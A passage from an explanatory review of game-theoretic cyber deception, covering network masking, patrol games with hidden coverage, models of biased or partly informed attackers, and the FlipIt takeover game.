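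The defender can hold the attacker to exactly m only when all the groups have the same average. The simplest way to do this is to make every machine look the same, which Schlenker and colleagues note is always optimal when it is possible and within the defender's budget. In the example, A and C have no look in common, so the defender cannot do this and has to settle for 6.

The bound also holds because an attacker who ignores all appearances and picks a machine at random gains m on average, whatever the defender does. A fully informed attacker can always do this, so it never has to accept an average gain below m, even if the defender randomises its masks.

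The naive attacker earns 3 by trusting what it sees, which is less than the 5.33 it would earn by guessing. Only an attacker who relies on appearances can be pushed below the average, and it can avoid this by no longer relying on them, even if it never finds out how the deception works.

To do better against informed attackers, a defender has to lower the average itself, by securing the real machines or adding decoys. Suppose the defender in the example adds a honeypot worth 0 that can show either look. The defender can then put one worthless machine behind each look, which gives averages of 5 and 3. The informed attacker's gain falls from 6 to 5, and the new lower bound is 4.

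### Finding the best masks

With three machines, the defender can check every arrangement, but Schlenker and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

The proof shows that a defender who could always find the best masks could also solve the partition problem, which asks whether a set of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For example, the numbers 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 add up to 10. Suppose a network has five machines worth these amounts and two traps worth −5 each, so that the average value is zero. One trap can show only L, the other only W, and the five machines can show either. The defender can hold a fully informed attacker to zero only if the machines behind each look add up to 5, which cancels the trap. Here, 3 + 2 and 3 + 1 + 1 work. But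 the number of possible splits doubles with every machine added, and no known method avoids the difficulty in every case.

The result is about the hardest cases, and a defender can usually get close to the best answer quickly. Schlenker and colleagues tested a greedy method that takes the machines in random order and gives each the look that keeps the attacker's best average as low as possible at that point. It repeats this for 1,000 random orders and keeps the best arrangement. In random networks of 15 machines it finished in under a second, while the exact method's running time grew rapidly with the number of looks. The greedy arrangement gave the attacker between 1.8 and 3.4 per cent more than the exact optimum. The method found an optimal arrangement in 142 out of 150 networks of 10 machines, and in 96 out of 150 networks of 20 machines. These results are not guaranteed, since Schlenker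 and colleagues also constructed networks where a very large number of the possible orders lose most of the benefit.

Without a budget, a naive attacker is easier to plan for. For each look, the defender checks whether the attacker can be led to choose it, which is possible if no machine is forced to show a look the attacker likes better. The defender then gives that look to low-value machines as long as they lower its average value, and gives the valuable machines looks that the attacker likes less. After doing this for every look, the defender uses the best of the resulting arrangements. The whole procedure takes polynomial time.

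With a budget, the naive case becomes NP-hard as well. The defender must choose which valuable machines to move out of the attacker's way without exceeding the budget. This is the knapsack problem, in which one chooses the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit, and the choice is no simpler when the attacker doesn't know about the deception.

### Planning for the wrong attacker

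A defender who plans for the fully informed attacker gets a minimax strategy. In the example, a defender who groups B with A never loses more than 6 to any attacker. But the defender gives up the chance to exploit a weaker attacker.

Schlenker and colleagues measured this trade-off by calculating the best masks for each kind of attacker and testing them against the other kind. They used random networks of 5 to 20 machines, with ten looks and machine values between 1 and 10. Against an informed attacker, masks designed for a naive one did much worse than the cautious masks designed for an informed one, except in networks of five machines. Against a naive attacker, the masks designed for it did far better than the cautious masks. The cautious masks protect every look in case the attacker chooses it, including looks that a naive attacker would never choose.

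These results assume, generously, that the defender knows the naive attacker's ranking exactly. A defender who has to guess the ranking risks the loss of 10 in the example, even if it correctly believes that the attacker is naive. The comparison therefore shows the most a defender could gain by exploiting naivety.

Models with a naive or unaware attacker are still common. In *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (2025), the defender knows which deception technique is active and the attacker does not. *Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs* (2024) uses a hypergame, in which each player acts on its own picture of the game and the attacker doesn't realise that its picture is wrong. The paper looks for "stealthy" strategies that never reveal the deception, partly because an attacker who discovers it might behave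 unpredictably. This precaution is sensible, but the strategy's value is known only while the attacker remains unaware. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin et al., 2024) studies how a defender's beliefs about the attacker's knowledge affect what an automated defence learns to do.

An attacker's knowledge can also change during an attack. *A Differentially Private Game Theoretic Approach for Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) extends the Cyber Deception Game to many rounds. After each attack, the attacker sees the machine's true value, so it learns how the defender masks machines and applies Bayes' rule in the next round. Changes to the network can also reveal information. If an attacker knows how many machines have each configuration and one machine disappears, it can work out that machine's configuration from the new counts.

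Ye and colleagues respond by adding random noise to the number of machines that appear to have each configuration. The defender adds honeypots if the noisy total exceeds the number of real machines, and takes machines offline if it falls short. The method uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record makes little difference to the probability of any output. The guarantee does not depend on how well the attacker reasons, but it weakens with every round, and Ye and colleagues limit the number of rounds for which the defender can rely on it.

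### Patrols that hide their strength

Nguyen and Xu's model is a security game. In these games, a defender has too few patrols to guard every target at once, so it randomises which ones to guard, and each target has some probability of having a patrol. In the standard version, the attacker watches long enough to learn these probabilities and then attacks the target that suits it best. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems built on such games, one for police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport and one for assigning air marshals to flights.

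Nguyen and Xu let the defender distort what the attacker sees. Rangers can hide from poachers, or use drones and local villagers to make a patrol look heavier than it is. If the true coverage of target i is x_i, the defender can show any coverage c_i with

x_i − α_i ≤ c_i ≤ x_i + β_i,

where α_i is its ability to hide patrols at that target and β_i its ability to exaggerate them. Nguyen and Xu compare three attackers:

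- The ignorant attacker is a naive attacker, who believes the coverage it is shown.
- The maximin attacker knows that the defender can deceive and assumes the worst. It treats each target as if the defender had hidden as much protection there as possible, which makes the coverage c_i + α_i, up to a maximum of 1.
- The equilibrium attacker works out what the defender would actually want to do, knowing that the defender is reasoning about it in the same way.

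Nguyen and Xu show that whenever the ordinary security game can be solved efficiently, the defender's strategy against any of the three can be computed efficiently too. This differs from the network game because a defender can divide a patrol's time between targets in any proportion, while each machine in the network has to show one look or another.

### Five targets

Nguyen and Xu construct a game with n targets to show how strong deception can be. The payoffs for n = 5 are as follows.

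| | Attacker, patrol present | Attacker, no patrol | Defender, patrol present | Defender, no patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | −12 | 8 | 125 | −8 |
| Each of targets 2–5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

The defender would very much like the attacker to go to target 1 and run into a patrol there.

An honest defender with a single patrol does best by covering each target 20 per cent of the time. The attacker then expects to gain 4 from any target, and under the usual rule for ties it attacks the one the defender prefers, target 1. The defender's average payoff is 0.2 × 125 − 0.8 × 8 = 18.6.

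If the honest defender can have as many patrols as it wants, it covers targets 2 to 5 all the time, so the attacker gains nothing there, and covers target 1 only 40 per cent of the time. The attacker's expected gain at target 1 is then also 0, and the defender's payoff is 45.2. More patrols at target 1 would hurt the defender, because they would deter the attacker from the only target the defender wants it to attack.

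A defender who can hide half of its coverage avoids this problem with one patrol. It covers target 1 about 67 per cent of the time but shows only 17 per cent, and covers each of the others about 8 per cent of the time. The ignorant attacker compares the coverage it sees, finds target 1 at least as attractive as the rest, and attacks it. The defender's payoff is 81.2, well above what it could get from unlimited patrols without deception.

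| Defender | Attacker | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One patrol, no deception | Sees the true coverage | 18.6 |
| Unlimited patrols, no deception | Sees the true coverage | 45.2 |
| One patrol, can hide up to 0.5 | Ignorant | 81.2 |
| One patrol, can hide up to 0.5 | Maximin | −1.9 |
| One patrol, can hide up to 0.5 | Equilibrium | −3.8 |

Nguyen and Xu prove that some game of this kind exists for any hiding ability, however small, but the games they construct become extreme as that ability shrinks. For a hiding ability of ε, their construction needs n targets, where n is more than 1/ε², and the defender's reward for a capture at target 1 is n³. A hiding ability of 0.05 therefore requires at least 401 targets. With 401 targets, the defender gains about 64 million from a capture at target 1 and loses 800 if the attack there succeeds. Because the theorem only shows that such games exist,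 it provides little information about a typical defender.

The maximin attacker knows that the defender could be hiding 50 percentage points of coverage at target 1, in which case the attacker would expect to lose 2 there. So it never attacks target 1, even if the defender hides nothing. The defender can still mislead it about the other four targets, and steers it to one with 62.5 per cent coverage. But the defender's payoff is then −1.9, which is worse than if it could not hide coverage.

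A smaller ability to hide coverage would have helped the defender. If the limit were 0.1, the maximin attacker would still find target 1 worth attacking, and the defender could cover it about 22 per cent of the time while showing 12 per cent. The defender's payoff would then be 21.7, compared with 18.6 for an honest defender. This attacker responds to how much the defender could be hiding, and beyond some point that suspicion hurts the defender more than the deception helps. Nguyen and Xu prove that, against a maximin attacker, a deceptive defender can never do better than an honest one with unlimited patrols.

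### How deception destroys commitment

The result for the equilibrium attacker has a different cause. The defender in a Stackelberg game benefits from being able to commit to an action it would later prefer not to take. Korzhyk and colleagues give a small example, in which the defender's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Attacker plays c | Attacker plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Defender plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
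| Defender plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Whatever the attacker does, the defender gets one more from a than from b. If the players move at the same time, the defender therefore plays a, the attacker plays c, and each gets 1. Now suppose the defender commits to playing a and b half the time each, and the attacker can see this. Options c and d are then equally good for the attacker, and by the usual rule for ties it plays d, which gives the defender 2.5 on average. In general, commitment under this rule never gives the defender less than a Nash equilibrium does, since the defender could always commit to its equilibrium strategy.

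The honest defender with one patrol makes the same kind of promise. When every target has 20 per cent coverage, the attacker is indifferent between them, but an attack on target 1 gives the defender a payoff of 18.6 and an attack on any other target gives it −4. The defender can therefore cover target 1 slightly less than 20 per cent of the time and the others slightly more, so that the attacker, who sees the difference, chooses target 1.

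The promise has no effect if the attacker cannot check the true coverage. If the attacker were sure to attack target 1, the defender would do better to move its patrol there permanently and gain 125. The attacker foresees this, so in the Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game it attacks target 1 less than 1 per cent of the time and each of the others about 25 per cent of the time. The defender then has no reason to move its patrol. The true coverage is still 20 per cent at every target and the attacker still gains 4, but the defender's payoff falls from 18.6 to −3.8.

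Nguyen and Xu prove that each Nash equilibrium of the game without deception has a matching equilibrium in the game with deception, with the same patrols and attacks. Korzhyk and colleagues had already proved that the attacker's payoff is the same in every Nash equilibrium of a security game. Nguyen and Xu combine these results to conclude that, under mild conditions, deception leaves the attacker's equilibrium payoff the same as honesty would and lowers the defender's payoff.

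The theorem seems to hold only if the coverage the defender shows proves nothing about the true coverage, a condition Nguyen and Xu do not state. The five-target game does not meet this condition, because the defender can hide its patrol but cannot exaggerate it. Suppose the defender shows 19 per cent coverage of target 1 and 20.25 per cent of each of the others. These add up to 100 per cent of its one patrol, so it has nothing left to hide and the attacker can be certain that the figures are true. The attacker's best choice is then target 1, which gives the defender 17.3. A defender facing −3.8 would switch to this plan, so the outcome with −3.8 cannot be an equilibrium of that game.

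A defender loses all the benefit of commitment when the attacker can infer nothing from what it sees. A defender with a limited ability to deceive can recover most of that benefit if it can show that it is not deceiving. The theorem's warning is sound for a defender that cannot show this.

### The simulations

Nguyen and Xu also ran simulations on random games with 100 targets, averaging each result over 200 games. The defender could hide or exaggerate coverage by 0.05 in one set of simulations and by 0.15 in the other. They also varied the ratio of patrols to targets and how much the players' interests conflicted.

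Against the ignorant attacker, the defender gained significantly more from deception than from the best honest strategy, and the gain was larger with the wider limit on deception. Deception also hurt the maximin attacker, but less. Its caution helped it most when the defender could deceive more. So the severe result for the maximin attacker in the five-target game is not typical of random games with modest limits on deception.

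Against the equilibrium attacker, the defender did substantially worse than if it had been honest, and the attacker's payoff was unchanged. These results follow from the theorem, so they assume that the attacker learns nothing from the coverage it sees. That assumption is hard to accept when the shown coverage can differ from the true coverage by at most 0.05, because the attacker then knows the true coverage to within five percentage points. The simulated loss is probably too large for defenders who can distort their coverage so little.

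### Why the two papers disagree

The three-machine network and the patrol game have quite different attackers. In the network, the best masks cut the fully informed attacker's gain from 10 to 6. In the patrol game, Nguyen and Xu find that deception harms the defender against their most sophisticated attacker.

| | Cyber Deception Game | Patrol game |
|---|---|---|
| What the most capable attacker observes | The looks and the rule behind them | The shown coverage only |
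| What the defender commits to | One fixed arrangement of masks | The shown coverage, but not the true coverage behind it |
| The players' interests | Exactly opposed | Partly shared in many games |

Schlenker and colleagues' powerful attacker knows more than Nguyen and Xu's equilibrium attacker, which reasons just as well but has to guess how the defender is deceiving it. The defender can be better off facing the attacker that knows more, because the defender can commit to a rule for deception if the attacker can see that rule. Telling the truth is usually one of the available rules, so being able to choose another cannot leave the defender worse off than telling the truth would.

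Nguyen and Xu considered letting the defender commit to a rule that links the true coverage to the shown coverage, but rejected the idea as unrealistic because the attacker would have to observe the entire rule. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues (2017) modelled a defender that does commit to a rule for what to reveal, as in the Bayesian persuasion models. The defender disguises some of its resources, and the attacker is unsure how many it has. This creates a trade-off between the benefits of secrecy and those of commitment.

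The effect of deception also depends on the players' interests. Committing first brings no advantage in a zero-sum game with randomisation, so deception cannot take one away. The five-target game is far from zero-sum, because an attack on target 1 can be the best outcome for both players. Network defence is often somewhat similar, since a defender who wants to study intruders may welcome an attack on a honeypot. Schlenker and colleagues exclude this possibility by making their game zero-sum, but Zhu and colleagues' survey describes a later masking model, the Cyber Camouflage Game, in which the payoffs need not be opposite.

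An intruder who scans a network normally sees how its systems appear but not the rule that determines their appearance, so it is closer to Nguyen and Xu's attacker than to a fully informed one. The fully informed attacker is still a useful worst case when the payoffs are close to zero-sum. When they are not, a defender who hides everything may also hide the commitments that would have influenced the attacker.

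Deception can help a defender even when the attacker is sophisticated and the defender cannot commit. In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026), a defender guards two assets, one of them a decoy, and the attacker updates its beliefs as it watches where the defender sends resources. When the attacker has to choose, the defender puts resources on the decoy with probability 0.29. This leaves the attacker's beliefs about which asset is real split 53 to 47 per cent, and at those odds both assets are equally attractive to it. The paper shows that this ambiguity gives the defender its best result. It calls this "purposeful deception" and contrasts it with deception for its own sake, which can make the outcome worse. The defender here benefits from hiding which asset is real, whereas in the five-target game the attacker knows what every target is worth and the defender can hide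 only where the patrol goes.

### When the attacker's knowledge makes no difference

Kouam and Rass (2026) found in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* that the attacker's knowledge matters in some networks and not in others. In their model, the attacker is already inside the network and moves step by step towards a critical machine, while the defender places a limited number of detectors along the way. They compare an attacker who sees where the detectors are, a blind one who thinks every position is equally likely, and one with uncertain beliefs that the defender can influence.

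In their small example, the attacker can complete either of two short routes in time with probability 0.80, and a long one with probability 0.35. The defender has one detector. An attacker who sees the detector takes a short route without it and succeeds with probability 0.80, wherever the detector is. An attacker who cannot see it has no reason to prefer either short route, so if the defender can predict which one the attacker will take, putting the detector there stops the attack completely.

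Kouam and Rass require the defender to choose fixed positions, as Schlenker and colleagues do, because randomised instructions are hard to carry out in practice. The restriction hurts the defender here, because one who secretly tossed a coin to decide which short route to watch would hold the attacker to 40 per cent, even if the attacker knew the choice was made that way.

They then applied the model to attack graphs, which map the steps an intruder can take, for three real systems. In the graph of the MiR100, a mobile robot used in warehouses, most routes pass through the same few machines or weaknesses. The best positions for the detectors were the same against all three attackers. The graph of Unguard, a web application built with deliberate flaws for security testing, has four largely separate lines of attack and no single bottleneck. The best positions in that graph depended on what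 the attacker knew. With five well-placed detectors, the attacker's chance of success fell to 9 per cent, compared with 27.5 per cent when the defender guarded the shortest route.

The modelled detectors never miss, so real ones would do worse than these figures. But the effect of the bottlenecks does not depend on the exact numbers. An attacker that must pass through a bottleneck cannot use its knowledge to avoid a detector there, so the defender can protect that point without first deciding how much the attacker knows.

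## Attackers who reason imperfectly

Most attackers described so far either believe whatever they see or draw the correct conclusion from it. Many real intruders probably do neither. They suspect a trap but stop thinking too soon, or notice a warning sign and explain it away. Several groups of researchers have modelled such attackers, but they measure attacker intelligence differently. Intelligence can mean how far the attacker reasons about the defender's reasoning, what it knows to be possible, how often it spots a fake, or how quickly it changes its mind. A defence that works against an attacker weak in one of these respects may fail against an attacker weak in another.

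### Reasoning about the other side's reasoning

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models a decision-maker who cannot see the true state of the world. The decision-maker assigns a probability to each possible state, revises these probabilities after every action and observation, and chooses actions for their long-run reward. An interactive POMDP adds a second decision-maker, so each side is also uncertain about what the other believes and wants. Each side then has beliefs about the other's beliefs about its own beliefs, and so on without end, so the modeller has to stop at a fixed depth.

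Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar (2021), in *Cyber Attack Intent Recognition and Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs*, used this method to control a single honeypot. Their level-0 attacker plans as if nobody were responding to it. Their level-1 defender assumes it faces a level-0 attacker and tracks how that attacker's beliefs change. A level-2 defender can also allow for an attacker that suspects deception. In this model, an attacker's intelligence is partly its level and partly how likely it initially thinks decoys are.

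The defender wants to find out what the attacker is after. One type of attacker steals sensitive data, such as employees' private records. Another alters critical data, such as the files that configure a service. A third wants permanent access with full administrator rights. The defender can add or remove decoy sensitive or critical data, add weaknesses for the attacker to exploit, and mislead the attacker about its access rights. The defender always knows when the attacker touches a decoy, but has to infer other actions from unreliable logs.

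The attacker cannot tell decoy data from real data, but it can tell sensitive data from critical data. In the model, a machine can hold only one kind of real valuable data, so a decoy of the wrong kind can reveal the deception. *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent* (Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar, 2020), an earlier version of the work, describes a data thief who leaves on finding the wrong kind of data, because the thief has no use for it and now suspects a trap.

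Shinde and colleagues compared three defenders over 30 simulated attacks. With no decoys, the attacker stayed for 4.42 steps on average. With every decoy and weakness in place from the start, it stayed for only 2.93, often because it found data it did not expect. The third, adaptive defender kept it for 5.81 steps. This defender usually began by misleading the attacker about its access rights, then watched what it searched for before putting out a matching decoy. The defender often became nearly certain of the attacker's type within six steps. On a real test machine with scripted attacks, the logs were harder to interpret, but the defender still came close to identifying the type.

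The simulated attackers behaved as the defender's model assumed, so these results show how well the defender does when it is right about how the attacker thinks. Shinde and colleagues also tried a level-2 defender who believed that the attacker assigned a 10 per cent probability to decoys. The attacker then often left quickly. This slight suspicion undid much of the benefit, at least for a defender who wanted to study the attacker. An early exit might suit a defender who only wanted the attacker gone, but the model contains a single machine, so it cannot show where the attacker goes next.

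### One belief update, with and without the error

In *Modeling Cognitive Biases in Decision-Theoretic Planning for Active Cyber Deception*, Shinde and Doshi (2024) added two common errors of human judgement to this framework. One is the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's actions by their character or ability instead of their circumstances. The other is confirmation bias, which here means giving too little weight to evidence against one's existing beliefs.

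In their small example, the attacker is on a machine that is either critical or a honeypot, and the defender is either active or passive. An active defender fights back on a critical machine but does nothing on a honeypot, where it wants the attacker to stay. A passive defender never does anything. The attacker initially thinks the two kinds of defender are equally likely. The machine is in fact a honeypot, and the attacker sees the defender do nothing.

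In this example, a rational attacker can see that the machine is a honeypot and knows that either kind of defender would do nothing there. It therefore learns nothing about the defender from the observation, and its belief stays at 50 per cent.

The biased attacker does not know that honeypots exist, so it cannot connect the defender's behaviour to the type of machine. It reckons that an active defender does nothing half the time and a passive one does nothing all the time. By Bayes' rule, its belief that the defender is passive becomes

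(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3.

The attacker has mistaken a tactic for weakness. Its arithmetic is correct, and the error comes entirely from what it leaves out.

If the attacker sees the defender plant a decoy, a sign that the defender is active, ordinary updating would raise its belief in an active defender from 33 to 74 per cent. With confirmation bias, the belief rises only to 60 per cent. Shinde and Doshi produce this effect by raising the probability of each observation to a power before applying Bayes' rule. The power is 1 if the observation matches what the attacker predicted, and it falls as the mismatch grows. In this example it is about 0.64.

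They then ran 100 simulated attacks with each of three attackers, all on a honeypot. The rational attacker recognised the honeypot and left after 2.37 steps on average, usually having only searched for files. The defender predicted this early exit and did not compute a plan to engage the attacker. The attacker with both errors stayed for 6.26 steps. It looked for accounts, raised its access rights, found the data and altered it, as it would have done on a real system.

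Most of this difference may come from ignorance, however. The biased attacker has no concept of a honeypot and receives the same reward for altering data on any machine, so it has little reason to leave even if it judges all its evidence perfectly. Shinde and Doshi isolate confirmation bias in a separate comparison of beliefs. After an attacker without the bias finds the data, its belief that the defender is active rises from about 34 to 51 per cent, and then to 56 per cent one step later. With the bias, the belief rises from about 34 to 37 per cent, and then to 45 per cent. The bias delays suspicion, but both attackers take the same actions in this comparison.

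### Different games in each player's mind

Hypergame theory models games in which a player may not know about some of the other players or actions, or may be wrong about the payoffs. An attacker who has never heard of honeypots is one such player. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors game in which one player does not know that scissors is allowed.

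In rock-paper-scissors, a player who doesn't know about scissors should always choose paper, which beats rock and draws with paper. The opponent's gain depends on what it knows about the first player. If it knows all three moves and assumes the first player does too, it plays each a third of the time and breaks even on average. If it knows that the first player is unaware of scissors, it plays scissors and wins every round.

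In a first-level hypergame, nobody realises that the players see different games, while in a second-level hypergame at least one player does. An attacker's intelligence in a hypergame therefore has two components: how complete the attacker's picture of the game is, and whether the attacker realises that the defender's picture may differ.

Decoys usually produce a second-level hypergame. In *A Theory of Hypergames on Graphs for Synthesizing Dynamic Cyber Defense* (2020), the defender's map of the network labels a decoy correctly, while the attacker's map labels it as a regular host. The attacker can therefore follow a route that it thinks is succeeding but that achieves the defender's goal. *Secure-by-synthesis network with active deception and temporal logic specifications* (2020) uses the same error by the attacker to plan for two goals at once, such as keeping the attacker away from a particular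 host permanently and ensuring that it eventually visits a decoy. Zhu and colleagues describe a hypergame by Ferguson-Walter et al. that consists of the true game and a derived game for each side.

Trencsenyi and colleagues found 49 papers that use hypergames to guide a player's decisions, and cybersecurity was the most active field. Practical applications often simplify the theory, including Foureye, one of the most detailed models of cyber defence among them.

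### Foureye

*Foureye* (Wan, Cho and colleagues, 2021) simulates a long contest over a network of 50 servers and databases, 450 smart devices and 75 honeypots. The attacker works through six stages, from reconnaissance to stealing data, and has eight strategies, including phishing, exploiting unknown software flaws and breaking encryption. The defender also has eight strategies. Four are conventional: firewalls, software patches, new encryption keys and the removal of compromised machines. The other four are deceptive: honeypots, false information about weaknesses, fake keys and hidden network connections.

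The stage of the attack limits which strategies make sense. The attacker knows the current stage, but the defender may not, and an unsure defender chooses from its full list of strategies. Each side predicts the other's next move from how often the other has used each strategy before. A player's uncertainty, g, is the probability that it has to guess at random instead of using this record.

The attacker's uncertainty is

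g = 1 − exp(−λ[1 + (1 − ad)c] / T),

where T is how long the attacker has watched the network and λ is a constant, set to 0.8. The cost of the current deception, c, runs from 1 to 3 and is 0 if the defender uses none. Wan and colleagues treat cost as a measure of quality. The attacker's intelligence is ad, its probability of detecting deception. The formula gives the following values.

| | Uncertainty at T = 1 | Uncertainty at T = 10 |
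|---|---|---|
| No deception | 55% | 8% |
| Costliest deception, ad = 0.5 | 86% | 18% |
| Costliest deception, ad = 0 | 96% | 27% |

Time matters more than intelligence in this model. An attacker who never detects a deception is far less uncertain after ten periods than one who is better at detecting deception is after a single period. The model therefore assumes that a persistent attacker will learn to get around the deception, even if they never recognise a decoy.

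The defender's uncertainty is 1 − exp(−8ad/T), where T is now how long the defender has watched the attacker. If ad is 0, the defender has no uncertainty, even at the start. This assumes that a deceived attacker reveals itself completely. An attacker who falls for every decoy can still be unpredictable, so the formula can understate the defender's uncertainty.

Wan and colleagues compared defences with and without deception, both when each player knew which strategy the other was using and when both were uncertain. Runs without deception ended by about round 80, while runs with it lasted much longer. The network survived longest, and its intrusion detector improved most, when deception was combined with uncertainty. Yet this combination gave the defender the lowest expected utility of the four, because deception takes a lot of resources and an uncertain defender sometimes picks a poor strategy.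 Whether deception was worth using therefore depends on whether one measures the network's lifetime or the defender's expected utility.

The longer lifetime is weaker evidence for deception than it seems. Without deception, the defender removes every machine its detector flags, whereas with deception it keeps low-risk flagged machines to learn from the intruder and recheck false alarms. The simulation counts the network as failed once half its machines are gone. The detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy machines, so if it checks every machine once a round, removing those false alarms alone would halve the network in about 69 rounds. Much of the difference in lifetime could therefore come from removing fewer machines, which a defender could do without decoys.

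The comparison also provides little evidence about attacker intelligence, because the two versions change what both players know at the same time, and knowing which strategy the defender is using differs from knowing which machines are honeypots. Wan and colleagues let ad range only from 0 to 0.5, so even their most perceptive attacker detects a simple honeypot half the time and an elaborate one a quarter of the time.

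### Whether to engage at all

In *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception*, Turner and colleagues object that most models assume the attacker has already decided to engage with its target. The objection applies to many models in the field. In Schlenker and colleagues' model, the attacker always attacks something, and Foureye replaces every attacker that leaves with a new one. The objection applies less well to signalling games, in which the attacker can withdraw, but those games explain that choice only by payoffs and probabilities.

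Turner and colleagues want to include psychology, and they propose a score for how likely an attacker is to engage:

(B − S) − R(E − D).

B is the attacker's belief that the target is worth exploiting, and S is its scepticism that the target is what it seems. E is the attacker's experience with deceptive devices, D is the fidelity of the deception, or how convincing it is, and R is the amount of reconnaissance. A positive score means the attacker probably engages, a negative score means it probably does not, and a score near zero means either is plausible. Intelligence corresponds mainly to E, and partly to S and R.

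Reconnaissance can raise or lower the attacker's score. Suppose B is 0.7 and S is 0.4, so an attacker who has not examined the target scores 0.3. If the attacker's experience is 0.8 and the deception's fidelity is 0.5, a full examination (R = 1) lowers the score to 0. If the experience is 0.5 and the fidelity 0.9, the same examination raises it to 0.7. Examining a decoy closely thus exposes a poor one but makes a good one more convincing, a plausible effect that is absent from most of the other models.

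The formula works poorly for real machines, though. A machine with no deception has D = 0, so the score falls by R × E. This means attackers should be less willing to attack a genuine target the more experienced they are and the more closely they look. When Turner and colleagues simulated a network without deception, the average score was −1.07 and no attacker engaged. They count this as a success because people in the matching experiment had little contact with decoys. But the formula also gives no reason for those people to attack the real machines.

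The other simulations are also weak support. Turner and colleagues inferred the input values from published experiments and then checked the output against those same experiments. They define R as lying between 0 and 1 but use values from 1.1 to 1.7. The input values in their table also differ from those in their text. For attackers who had been warned about deception, the values in the text give an average score of 0.25, and 97 per cent of simulated attackers engage. The values in the table give an average of 0, so about half would engage if the random variation is symmetric. Turner and colleagues call the exercise preliminary. They were still planning their own experiments, a series of hacking competitions where they would track participants' eye movements and heart rates.

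### Exploiting a bias the attacker may not have

These models give defenders a reason to look for a weakness in how attackers think and to design the deception around it. This is the explicit aim of Yang and Zhu's *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage*. In their model, an attacker moves along a five-step path towards a critical asset while the defender chooses when to switch between no deception, simple deception and sophisticated deception. The attacker gradually works out which is active.

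A weight λ between 0 and 1 represents confirmation bias. The attacker's new belief is λ times its old belief plus (1 − λ) times the belief given by Bayes' rule. The model also covers base-rate neglect, in which the attacker ignores its old belief and judges only by the latest evidence. Across 200 simulated attacks by each kind of attacker, the defender earned most against the one with base-rate neglect, less against the one with confirmation bias and least against the unbiased one.

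In these simulations, the defender knows which bias the attacker has. Shinde and Doshi's defender also plans for the attacker it faces. Neither comparison shows what happens to a defender who plans for a biased attacker and meets an unbiased one.

An invented example shows how that could go wrong. An attacker starts with a 10 per cent belief that a machine is a decoy and then sees a series of clues, each twice as likely on a decoy as on a real machine. An unbiased attacker thinks the machine is more likely than not a decoy after the fourth clue. If λ is 0.5 and the attacker applies Yang and Zhu's rule to its own belief each time, it reaches that point only after the sixth. A defender who relies on the bias could save effort by waiting until after the fifth clue to replace the decoy, but by then an unbiased attacker is 78 per cent sure that it is a decoy. Replacing the decoy after the third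 clue would work against both attackers, but the defender would have to make replacements more often.

The harm from misjudging an attacker depends on what the deception protects. When Shinde and Doshi's rational attacker leaves the honeypot early, the defender loses a chance to study the attacker, but no real data. Yang and Zhu's defender uses deception to keep the attacker away from a critical asset, so an attacker who sees through the deception may reach it.

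Hypergame theory can include this risk. Trencsenyi and colleagues describe Russell Vane's measure, in which g is a player's "fear of being outguessed". A strategy's value is (1 − g) times its expected payoff if the player's beliefs about the opponent are right, plus g times its worst payoff. In the rock-paper-scissors example, scissors earns 1 against someone who knows only rock and paper, and loses 1 to someone who has learned about scissors and answers with rock, so its value is 1 − 2g. Playing all three moves at random guarantees an average of 0, so exploiting the opponent's ignorance is better only if g is below one half. The defender still has to estimate g.

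Learning makes that estimate harder, because an attacker can lose a weakness during the attack. In Yang and Zhu's model, the defender does worse the longer the attacker stays. In a 20-step attack, the defender can expect to lose if it keeps any one deception throughout, but even one well-timed switch gives it a positive expected result. Changing the deception can therefore make up for some of what the attacker learns.

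Some weaknesses disappear faster than others. An attacker who doesn't know that honeypots exist can learn about them from a news article. Confirmation bias may last longer, but it does not always favour the defender, because it preserves whatever the attacker already believes. Once attackers are convinced that a network is full of traps, the bias makes them slow to trust the next decoy, so decoys become less useful as bait. They are also slow to accept that a real server is real, which may protect the server.

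## Attackers who keep trying, stay hidden or give up

An attacker who falls for a decoy today may come back tomorrow, so the value of a deception also depends on the attacker's persistence. Persistence can mean returning after each failure or eviction, staying inside a network unnoticed for months, or using up a lot of resources before giving up. An attacker can be persistent in one of these ways without the others. A script that guesses passwords makes thousands of attempts but uses almost no resources. A spy may break in only once and then quietly read email for a year.

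Security engineers also use "persistence" in a technical sense. In ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods, it means keeping a foothold on a machine even when the machine restarts or its passwords change, for instance by adding a program that runs at startup. A human or an AI agent can have this skill without being determined to continue, and malware may keep restarting long after its owner has lost interest.

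A defence against one kind of persistence may do nothing about another. Evicting an intruder ends a long stay in the system but does not prevent a new attempt. Making attacks require more resources discourages new attempts only if the attacker minds spending them.

### A contest over control

In *FlipIt* (2013), van Dijk, Juels and colleagues model repeated takeover as a contest for one resource, such as a password, a server or a whole network. Either player can move at any time, and whoever moved last has control. The attacker's move is a successful break-in, and the defender's is a remedy such as resetting the password or reinstalling the server. The moves are hidden, so a player finds out who had control only by moving, and the move is wasted if that player already had it.

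Every move has a cost, measured in units of time in control. A player's long-run benefit is

share of time in control − (cost per move × moves per unit of time).

If time is measured in 30-day months and a break-in costs the attacker the equivalent of 0.2 months of control, the attacker needs at least six days of control to make the break-in worthwhile.

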